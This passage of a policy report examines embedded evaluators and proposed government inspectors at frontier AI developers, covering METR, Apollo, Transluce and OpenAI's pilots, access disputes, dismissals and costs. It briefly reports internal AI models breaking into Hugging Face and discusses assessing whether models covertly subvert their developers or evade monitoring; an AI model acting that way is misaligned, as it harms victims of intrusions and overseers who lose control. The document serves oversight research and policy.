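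Neither promise defined the phrase, but its ordinary meaning is fairly clear. An employee can open documents that nobody has offered, read what colleagues write to each other and ask them what went wrong. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which evaluators would observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees.

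Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants this much access for similar reasons to Charnock and colleagues. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that the Hugging Face incident arose long before there was a finished model to test.

On 22 September, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow, including giving the company time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). OpenAI also said that outside groups could assess models during training, but Constantin notes in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) that it named no partner and set no terms of access.

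A week later, on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence gave its signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, until 31 December to engage outside auditors. Anthropic describes the pledge as a promise to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording is much weaker than Altman's, since it would cover an auditor who worked in the building but was given very little to read.

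### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR was already back at Anthropic when Amodei made his promise. Its staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly nine times as much work as in March. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge, mostly to analyse data.

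METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's index of test scores, which had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but considered this very uncertain.

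Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about the risks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a respectable reason. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

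Employee-like access therefore helps evaluators learn more without necessarily informing the public. It may even make publication harder, since the most useful evidence is often what a company most wants to keep secret. Bank examiners have the same difficulty with confidential reports, but their agencies can issue an order without publishing the evidence, whereas METR can only ask people to trust its conclusions.

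One reason to trust METR is that it publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. The findings led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

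### Has Anthropic kept its promise?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools. Some of them had presumably been there since August. Anthropic kept the right to make METR remove certain sensitive findings.

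The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of the summer's intrusion. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is harder to defend. The two companies announced in September that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Together, that would average at least $400 million a year, more than two-fifths of the NRC's total annual spending. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards.

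Anthropic will pay Accenture for this work, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic says that money from a common pool or from government would be better, and one of its own requirements is that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Gujarat's textile plants chose and paid their auditors in much the same way before the trial there. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Accenture can survive the loss of one client more easily than a small auditor can, but it has invested $1 billion in a new line of business and will not want to lose its first customer.

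METR avoids this problem by taking no fee, but it still depends on Anthropic for access. The main test of its independence will be whether Anthropic lets it stay after it publishes something Anthropic strongly dislikes.

### What OpenAI offered in November

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies what happens inside them. OpenAI gave each of the four a different subject:

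| Assessor | Subject | Access | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could detect it | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | Two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour and monitoring records | An assessment of that run, with a separate test of monitoring planned |
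| Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models and their written reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | One public report |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | The internal workings of models | Advice to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results that its developers want.)

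Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to send six people for four months. Transluce's pilot starts in early December and lasts six weeks. Both pilots have an end date, whereas Amodei promised a continuing arrangement.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the conditions. It says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also reviews and approves the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is sensible to protect trade secrets, but this power gives OpenAI a strong temptation to reject awkward assessors, as a bank would have if it could turn away its examiners.

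Employees are a more difficult source for the assessors. If an OpenAI employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish anything based on its discussions with staff unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions.

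The rule on confirmation can be defended, because an employee's remark over lunch may be wrong and the company should have a chance to correct it. The rule on unapproved employees is much harder to justify. The NRC's resident inspectors hear safety complaints directly from plant workers, and a worker with a complaint about management usually won't want management present.

OpenAI sees Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce keeps editorial control and can disclose whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar terms, under which OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

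Transluce also cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, since the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. The full findings on such models would instead go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees safety at the company.

Transluce takes disagreements over access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives, and finally to the same committee, which it can also approach directly. This is better than leaving disputes to the manager whose work is under review, but nobody outside OpenAI's structure can overrule the company.

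Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. In banking, cooling-off periods are meant to prevent capture, but Charnock and colleagues suggest them to protect a developer's intellectual property from evaluators who have seen its secrets. A ban on joining a rival would do that but would still let evaluators take jobs with the developer they had just assessed.

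Goodfire's role looks least like inspection. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but it might receive another offer, which gives it an unusually strong reason to please OpenAI.

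### The argument over access

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Messages would also be useful because they show what staff thought at the time, before anyone prepared an explanation for a visitor.

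OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek formal statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details.

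Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary pilots and thinks the company chose credible partners, but he argues that the pilots do not meet Altman's promise of 12 September. OpenAI did not mention that promise and presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible. But the critics are right about the promise, since Transluce rejects the description "employee-like" for its own access. OpenAI's best defence is that this is only the first phase, and that defence will weaken if the second phase has the same limits.

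The disagreement sharpened in early December, when Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company had intended to give. He also accused Meinke of trying to influence a decision while talks were continuing, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Chen's use of "initial" leaves open the possibility that OpenAI will grant more access.

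Narrow access is sometimes enough. METR is studying a single training run at OpenAI, sets its own priorities within it, and can reach a useful conclusion about that run. Apollo's task is much broader. One of the claims it agreed to assess is that OpenAI's models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single example could disprove that claim, but supporting it would require looking across most of the places where the company uses its models. If Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo could study its part of the training thoroughly, find nothing, and still know very little about the claim. Nightingale similarly concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient to assess what Apollo had set out to assess.

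Apollo had said earlier that the terms did not meet its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It went ahead anyway, which was probably reasonable because the alternative was to see less. The decision also shows how little bargaining power a private evaluator has. Apollo has complained in public, but if it leaves, OpenAI can invite a less demanding evaluator.

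Apollo's complaint also counts against the simplest worry about capture, that assessors who work closely with a company will become unwilling to criticise it. Apollo had previously tested OpenAI's methods for preventing models from scheming, yet its head of research still spoke out. Faisal reports that OpenAI has resisted publicly led oversight, arguing that the US government lacks the expertise and that outside organisations such as Apollo can help the industry keep itself safe. That argument depends on those organisations getting enough access to do the job.

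### Three dismissed researchers

By 9 October OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing information with METR. The three then said publicly that they feared OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face intrusion. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's promise had been "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

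The two accounts do not directly contradict each other. OpenAI could have had a genuine complaint about confidentiality, and the researchers could still be right about the company's intentions. Dealing with METR had been part of Korbak's job, so the dispute in his case is presumably over whether he went beyond that job. Outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair without knowing what information was shared and whether anyone had authorised it.

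Whatever their reason, the dismissals may discourage other staff from talking to assessors. Segarra, Wyatt and Simpson were inspectors who suffered for unwelcome findings. An AI developer has no direct power over a METR employee's career, but it has a great deal of power over its own employees who might tell METR where to look. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help, and would also protect the company from leaks unrelated to safety. OpenAI's approved list is one such rule, but it protects only conversations the company has already chosen to allow.

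### Minimum conditions and a fuller design

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has tried to give evaluators a common position by endorsing embedded assessments and publishing a standard, AEF-1. The standard sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and openness about its methods. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot at OpenAI, which should make it easier to compare assessments and to notice what a company withheld. Companies don't have to accept the standard's conditions, but they may find a published condition harder to refuse than a private request.

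Charnock and colleagues go further in the paper they published in September through GovAI, a research organisation that works on AI policy. They divide the design of an assessment into seven questions:

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least all three, with other areas later |
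| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should it last? | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously, with periodic flexible reviews as a stopgap |
| When should it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after events or unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
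| What terms should apply? | Access rights, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of these in advance |
| What should they publish? | Nothing, a statement that the review took place, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody formally, a senior employee, the board or government | A senior employee, then the board, then government if the others fail |

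(Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developers intend, instead of deceiving them or cheating on its tasks.)

A developer would be allowed to redact sensitive information before publication but not to remove a finding because it was unfavourable. Evaluators would disclose any redaction that mattered to their conclusions. The developer would then publish a response stating which recommendations it would adopt and how, and would report on its progress. The progress reports would address a weakness in several of the older regimes, such as meat inspection at Jarratt, where the same violations kept coming back.

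The November pilots match parts of this design. Transluce agreed its terms before starting, and it can take concerns to a board committee and disclose important redactions. The pilots differ from the design most in access and duration. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers explain any refusal to the evaluator. At OpenAI, Transluce will report which requests the company declined, which puts some pressure on OpenAI but doesn't entitle Transluce to an explanation.

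Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that employee-like access also has drawbacks. Evaluators on site may come across secrets unrelated to their work, and helping them takes up staff time. Developers may also fear that evaluators will uncover something that damages their reputation or exposes them to a lawsuit. The paper suggests that developers supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work and limit what they can take off site. These measures would make secrets safer, but some would also remove the advantages that justify putting evaluators in the building. An evaluator who always has a company escort will hear less from employees, and a developer could keep evaluators away from an embarrassing project by labeling it unrelated.

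None of the seven questions is about how long the same evaluator should stay at one company. This hardly matters in a six-week pilot, but it would matter much more under the continuous assessments that Charnock and colleagues recommend. An evaluator could spend years beside the same researchers, and few other developers would have comparable work to move them to. The NRC and the OCC can rotate their inspectors among many more sites.

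## Government evaluators inside AI developers: proposals and design

The private evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic see what the companies agree to show them. Several proposals would replace that agreement with a law. The proposals differ on whether on-site evaluators should work for the government and whether anyone should be able to stop a model's release.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that government staff supervise AI companies. A law would bar a company from training a model above some threshold of computing power unless it accepted supervision. Supervisors would begin with regular reports, and could then ask for more information, observe internal meetings and interview staff at any level. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require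 changes or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills argues that supervision lets a government learn about a fast-changing technology before committing to detailed rules, and find out about capabilities that a company has not announced.

A government could supervise AI developers continuously without stationing staff permanently at their offices. It could assign a team to each developer, give the team a steady supply of records and the right to request anything else, and send people on site when there was a reason to visit. Some supporters of continuous supervision prefer this arrangement because most of an AI company's evidence is digital, though for security reasons they would have close study of a model's inner workings done on site. The bank studies give little reason to disagree, since none of them isolated the effect of having supervisors permanently on site. But supervisors based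 elsewhere will miss what employees mention in informal conversation.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) comes closest to proposing resident inspectors. It would embed a team of federal examiners at each company that builds the most advanced models, with full access to its facilities and models during development. It cites the oversight of banks and nuclear plants and the work of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which stations staff inside weapons factories. The examiners would deal only with national security, not content moderation or business decisions. The framework does not settle whether they could stop a release.

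Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also wants government examiners. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a standing oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's teams for the largest banks, alongside separate teams that test the models. Private verifiers might later help check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, but only the government would judge whether the framework is good enough. Combining tests with examinations is sensible, given what the OCC's examiners missed at Wells Fargo by checking only procedures.

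### Private evaluators on government business

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants evaluators inside AI developers at all times, reading internal messages and logs and questioning executives. He would give the job to private evaluators working at the government's request, because they have expertise that officials lack and safety staff at the companies already know them. Several agencies are also competing to control AI policy. Expertise built up in one agency could go to waste if another won, but private evaluators could work for whichever agency did. He also considers embedding government officials in the companies too intrusive, and compares it to the Chinese Communist Party's presence inside Chinese companies.

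Leicht is right that private organisations currently have more of the necessary skill than the government. His argument about intrusion is weaker, because private evaluators would see the same things as government inspectors, and in his plan a White House official could set their tasks by telephone. A company worried about political interference might not feel much safer just because the person reading its messages worked for a contractor. Leicht also concedes that the evaluators could become too close to their hosts and that the government would need its own staff to oversee them, so his plan only postpones the need for official expertise. But he makes a good point about capture, supported by the Gujarat trial, that a company has less power over its evaluators once the government requires the evaluation.

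OpenAI would keep government evaluators further away. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes that the Commerce Department's AI centre evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it has the staff to do so. The centre could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. This is a reasonable protection against a slow agency, but a company in a hurry would benefit when the agency is short of staff. OpenAI does ask Congress to fund the centre properly. Private assessors certified by the centre would periodically examine models that companies use internally.

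In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes five principles for legislation, one of which is embedded evaluators. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and wider control of the pace of development. Anthropic already hosts METR, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would mainly impose on its competitors a practice it has already accepted.

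The two companies also disagree about state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should be mainly a floor, which states could exceed, and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. That would also prevent states from sending their own inspectors, who might be tougher or more lenient than federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues found such a difference between state and federal bank examiners.

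### The case against going on site

Many of the arguments against supervision come from its supporters. Wills warns that officials with wide discretion may act arbitrarily, that companies may not know how to comply, and that overeager supervisors could delay useful products. An agency that holds companies' secrets also attracts hackers. An opponent could add that examiners were inside JPMorgan and Wells Fargo, and inspectors at Davis-Besse and Jarratt, when failures occurred there. Their presence may have reassured people more than it should have. In the studies by Bisetti and by Degryse and colleagues, supervisors changed banks' behaviour without visiting them. A government might therefore do better to demand records, protect whistleblowers and let the courts make companies pay for harm.

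This argument is strong against relying on physical presence but weaker against access. The models that broke into Hugging Face were internal, so a test before public release would have come too late. Courts also act only after the harm, and a company could not pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. The opponent's best point is that the burden of proof falls on the government, which should be able to say what staff placed at a developer would learn that they could not learn from their own office.

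### Bills and state laws

None of the main federal proposals before Congress in early December 2026 clearly gives officials a permanent place inside a developer.

| Measure | Main checks on developers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Independent audits, incident reports, assessments of catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House in July |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside review, emergency power to stop dangerous models | Outline published in November; bill text still to come |
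| Senator Cantwell's principles | Federal testing | Published in October; not a bill |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Safety frameworks, transparency, incident reports | Enacted |

The FRONTIER Act would place heavier duties on larger developers and set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027. Leicht, writing before November's elections, doubted that Congress would act in time to matter.

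The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger protections. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), one of the three sponsors promises "an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work. The bill's text will have to specify whether the reviewers would be officials or private auditors. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her principles on 7 October, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

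The three state laws deal mainly with documents, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them. California's law came first and inspired the other two. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says the California law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and on government bodies to verify what the companies say. Verification could in principle include visits, but these would fall far short of a resident inspector. According to Leicht, a few states, including California, have also adopted systems of private verification.

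### The Commerce Department's centre

The federal body closest to filling this role is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It assesses models under voluntary arrangements with companies.

The US centre for AI safety is poorly equipped for resident inspection. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April a new director lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

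Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in *The Information* that the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. But the accounts came from different reporters and broadly agree.

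Some people think the move could bring the centre more attention and money. The move would also make it harder for evaluators to publish a result the President disliked. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but outsiders could not tell while the reports stay unpublished. Moss learned of the alleged rewriting of reports in Australia's agriculture department only because a minister had ordered an inquiry.

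### How far the analogy goes

ARI would cover only developers that have spent at least $100 million in a year on training and have begun or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ calculations. Only a handful of companies qualify, so even a large team of inspectors at each would be affordable. But having so few firms also makes it harder to rotate inspectors, since each would arrive at a new posting knowing a direct competitor's secrets.

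The largest gap is the lack of agreed safety measures. Reactors have leak limits and banks have capital ratios, but researchers still dispute how to measure whether a model is deceiving its developers. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would give federal agencies six months to publish hazard levels, with safeguards for each, modeled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Scientists know much more about how germs spread than about how a model might escape control, so the first version would probably need a lot of correction. It would still be better than nothing, since Segarra lost her case partly because the standard she applied was only advice.

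AI also changes faster than the older industries, so an inspector's knowledge of a particular model soon goes out of date. Rotation would therefore lose less useful knowledge than it does at a reactor, although each new inspector would still have to build contacts and learn how the company makes decisions.

The pay gap between government and industry may be harder to manage at AI developers than at banks. Wills expects capture to be a particular danger where companies can offer much higher salaries than the government. OpenAI suggests flexible hiring rules and temporary tours of duty for AI researchers. Tours would bring in skilled people quickly, but they would also rely on staff moving between industry and government, and a researcher on a two-year tour may already know which company they hope to join afterwards.

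Like banks, AI companies keep digital records, which a second inspector can reread months later. This makes them easier to inspect in one way than slaughterhouses, where an animal's temperature can't be rechecked after the fact. But there would be too many records for inspectors to read themselves, so they would have to rely on AI for much of the reading, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI. METR analysed Anthropic's data with Anthropic's own models, but a permanent inspectorate should use another company's models.

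The strongest reason for inspectors to work on site is the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copied them could run the model elsewhere. Inspectors who work on the company's machines don't need a copy, though each inspector is another person a spy could bribe.

Political misuse is a much greater danger at an AI developer than in a slaughterhouse. An AI company holds its users' private conversations, and its products influence what people read. ARI says the Trump administration already regularly prevents frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria. An official with an employee's access could find material to use against the company or its customers. Congress could limit inspectors to listed safety risks, bar them from viewing identifiable user data without a warrant, and require a record of every search. These limits would sometimes slow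 an urgent investigation.

### Guarding against capture

The best-supported defence against capture is to repeat some of the inspectors' work without warning. A team from another office would recheck a random fifth of it, as the engineers did in Gujarat. The trial by Duflo and colleagues could not isolate the effect of the rechecks, but an inspector who hid ten faults, each with a 20% chance of a recheck, would have an 89% chance of being caught if the second team never missed anything. Rechecks would require extra staff and give a second group of people access to the company's secrets. Developers would also have to preserve the models and records that the first inspector saw.

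Inspectors should also rotate after two or three years and, between postings, work on examinations that compare all the developers on one subject. The evidence for rotation is weaker, consisting largely of the NRC's judgement and the early finding that unfamiliar inspectors in the Gulf of Mexico imposed harsher penalties. The short term is a guess based on how quickly knowledge of a model goes out of date. ARI would also require rotation and limits on the revolving door, but does not specify a length for either.

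Barring inspectors for one year from joining a developer they recently examined, as in banking, seems a fair compromise. A lifetime ban like the one Bair proposed would deter too many good researchers.

### Guarding against retaliation

An inspector's original finding should go into a permanent file that their manager cannot edit. The manager could still overrule the finding, but would have to write down why. Segarra was willing to work on those terms, and GAO could have learned from such a file why the OCC dropped its examiners' proposed findings. The law should also protect inspectors who report faults, including breaches of guidance, as part of their ordinary duties. These protections would make it harder to dismiss an inspector who is bad at the job, and the permanent file would be a target for theft.

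Developers' employees need protection as well. They should be able to talk to an inspector without asking or telling their employer, as workers at nuclear plants can. OpenAI's rules for Apollo and its dismissal of three researchers show why employees might otherwise keep quiet. OpenAI's own blueprint supports protecting staff who take credible concerns to regulators. Some employees will pass on gossip or complain out of spite, so inspectors would need to confirm what they hear and keep unrelated secrets to themselves.

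Protecting the head of the inspectorate is harder. Congress could give that person a fixed term, but President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in 2025, years before the commissioner's term ended. Publishing findings on a fixed schedule might help more, because an interruption would at least be visible.

### Paying for it

Developers should pay a compulsory levy set by a formula in law. With five developers, each would pay a fifth of the budget on average, a larger share than Washington Mutual paid its regulator. None of them should therefore be able to switch regulators the way that bank could. The agency should be able to spend the levy without an annual vote, as the OCC can, so that it stays open during a government shutdown. Congress would have less control, because it could no longer correct a bad inspectorate simply by cutting its budget.

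ARI would send private verifiers' fees through a fund run by the regulator, and cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from any one developer. A low cap would be hard to meet in such a small market. A verifier that worked equally for five developers and had no other clients would get 20% of its income from each, so a cap below 20% would force it to find other work.

### Foreign pressure

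Foreign governments are likely to press for stricter inspection of American AI where a failure could hurt their own citizens, as the United States did with Australian beef. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's safety testing before they allow its use. OpenAI notes that American companies already work with Britain's AI Security Institute and have signed the European Union's code of practice.

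The United States could let trusted foreign institutes repeat a sample of its tests on released models, as inspectors at American ports retest imported beef. It should also let their staff join some inspections, because approval on paper is not enough, as the bribery in Brazil showed. Foreign visitors would add security risks and might have aims other than safety.

Retesting would not cover models that companies use only internally. A foreign government would depend on the American inspectors' reports for those models, so the reports should come out within weeks, rather than the 18 months the Australian summary took.

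Competition will probably create pressure to weaken inspection. A developer can argue that delays help China, or move a training run to a country with no inspectors. Amodei's answer to the argument about China, as Mowshowitz summarises it, is that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That answer will be less convincing if the lead shrinks. Congress could discourage developers from moving training abroad by requiring equivalent inspection of any frontier model sold in the United States, as it does for imported meat. American officials would then have to audit foreign inspectors, and other countries might demand to audit American ones.

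### What a finding should trigger

To avoid another Jarratt, a finding about an AI developer should have a set consequence. The time limits below are only illustrations.

| Finding | Consequence | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A fault with no immediate danger | Written notice and a deadline | Inspector |
| The same fault again, or a missed deadline | Review by an outside team within 30 days | Nobody; it is automatic |
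| A fault that could cause severe harm | Report to the agency's head and the developer's board within a day | Inspector |
| An internal model acting outside its limits | Pause in that model's work for up to 12 hours | Senior inspector on site |
| An imminent risk of severe harm | Order to halt training, internal use or release | Named senior official, then a court |

An automatic review could lead inspectors to avoid recording a second fault, so the random rechecks would have to look for missing records too.

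Pausing an internal model is more like stopping a slaughter line than shutting down a reactor, because developers save copies of a model during training and can usually resume from the latest one. If a training run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each, a 12-hour pause would waste about $2.4 million. The inspector should have to justify that loss, but it is small compared with the harm from an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Withdrawing a model from public use is more like closing a bank, because hospitals and businesses may depend on the model, so a senior official should make that decision.

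ARI offers a reasonable design for the senior official's order. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This makes political misuse harder, but it might encourage officials to wait for more proof, as they did at Silicon Valley Bank. ARI goes too far in suggesting that development should halt whenever the two sides dispute whether a safeguard is adequate. Without agreed safety measures, such disputes would be common, and an inspector could stop almost any project by starting one.

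Officials who decide not to act should have to give written reasons within days, instead of a year later as at Davis-Besse.

### The cost of sixty posts

Suppose the government places ten evaluators at each of five developers and adds a 20% reserve, for a total of 60 posts. If each post costs $500,000 a year, including pay, equipment and security, the total is $30 million a year. If matching the companies' job offers raises the cost to $2 million a post, the total is $120 million a year. These inputs are all assumptions, and the totals leave out the computing power needed to test models.

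| | Annual budget | $30m as a share | $120m as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | 300% | 1,200% |
| CAISSI's British counterpart | About $80 million | 38% | 150% |
| NRC, fiscal 2024 | $944 million | 3% | 13% |
| Federal meat inspection, fiscal 2024 | About $1.2 billion | 2.5% | 10% |

CAISSI's whole budget would pay for 20 posts at the lower cost, or five at the higher. But even $120 million is modest by the standards of the older inspectorates. If a levy covered it, each developer would pay $24 million, while Anthropic and Accenture together expect to spend an average of at least $400 million a year on evaluation.

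The ten spare posts would leave almost no cover for vacancies. Five weeks of leave and two weeks of training for each of the 50 evaluators would use nearly seven of those posts. Handovers would use almost three more if a third of the evaluators moved each year and each handover took two months. A recheck team of ten would bring the total to 70 posts, costing $35 million or $140 million.

Hiring the evaluators would probably be harder for the agency than funding them would be for Congress. Fifty evaluators would be about 20 times the number METR had at Anthropic in the autumn, and they would work all year. Even if only half of the $2 million per post were salary, an evaluator would earn more than twice as much as the President. At $500,000 a post, the agency would have to rely more on people who want the work for its own sake.
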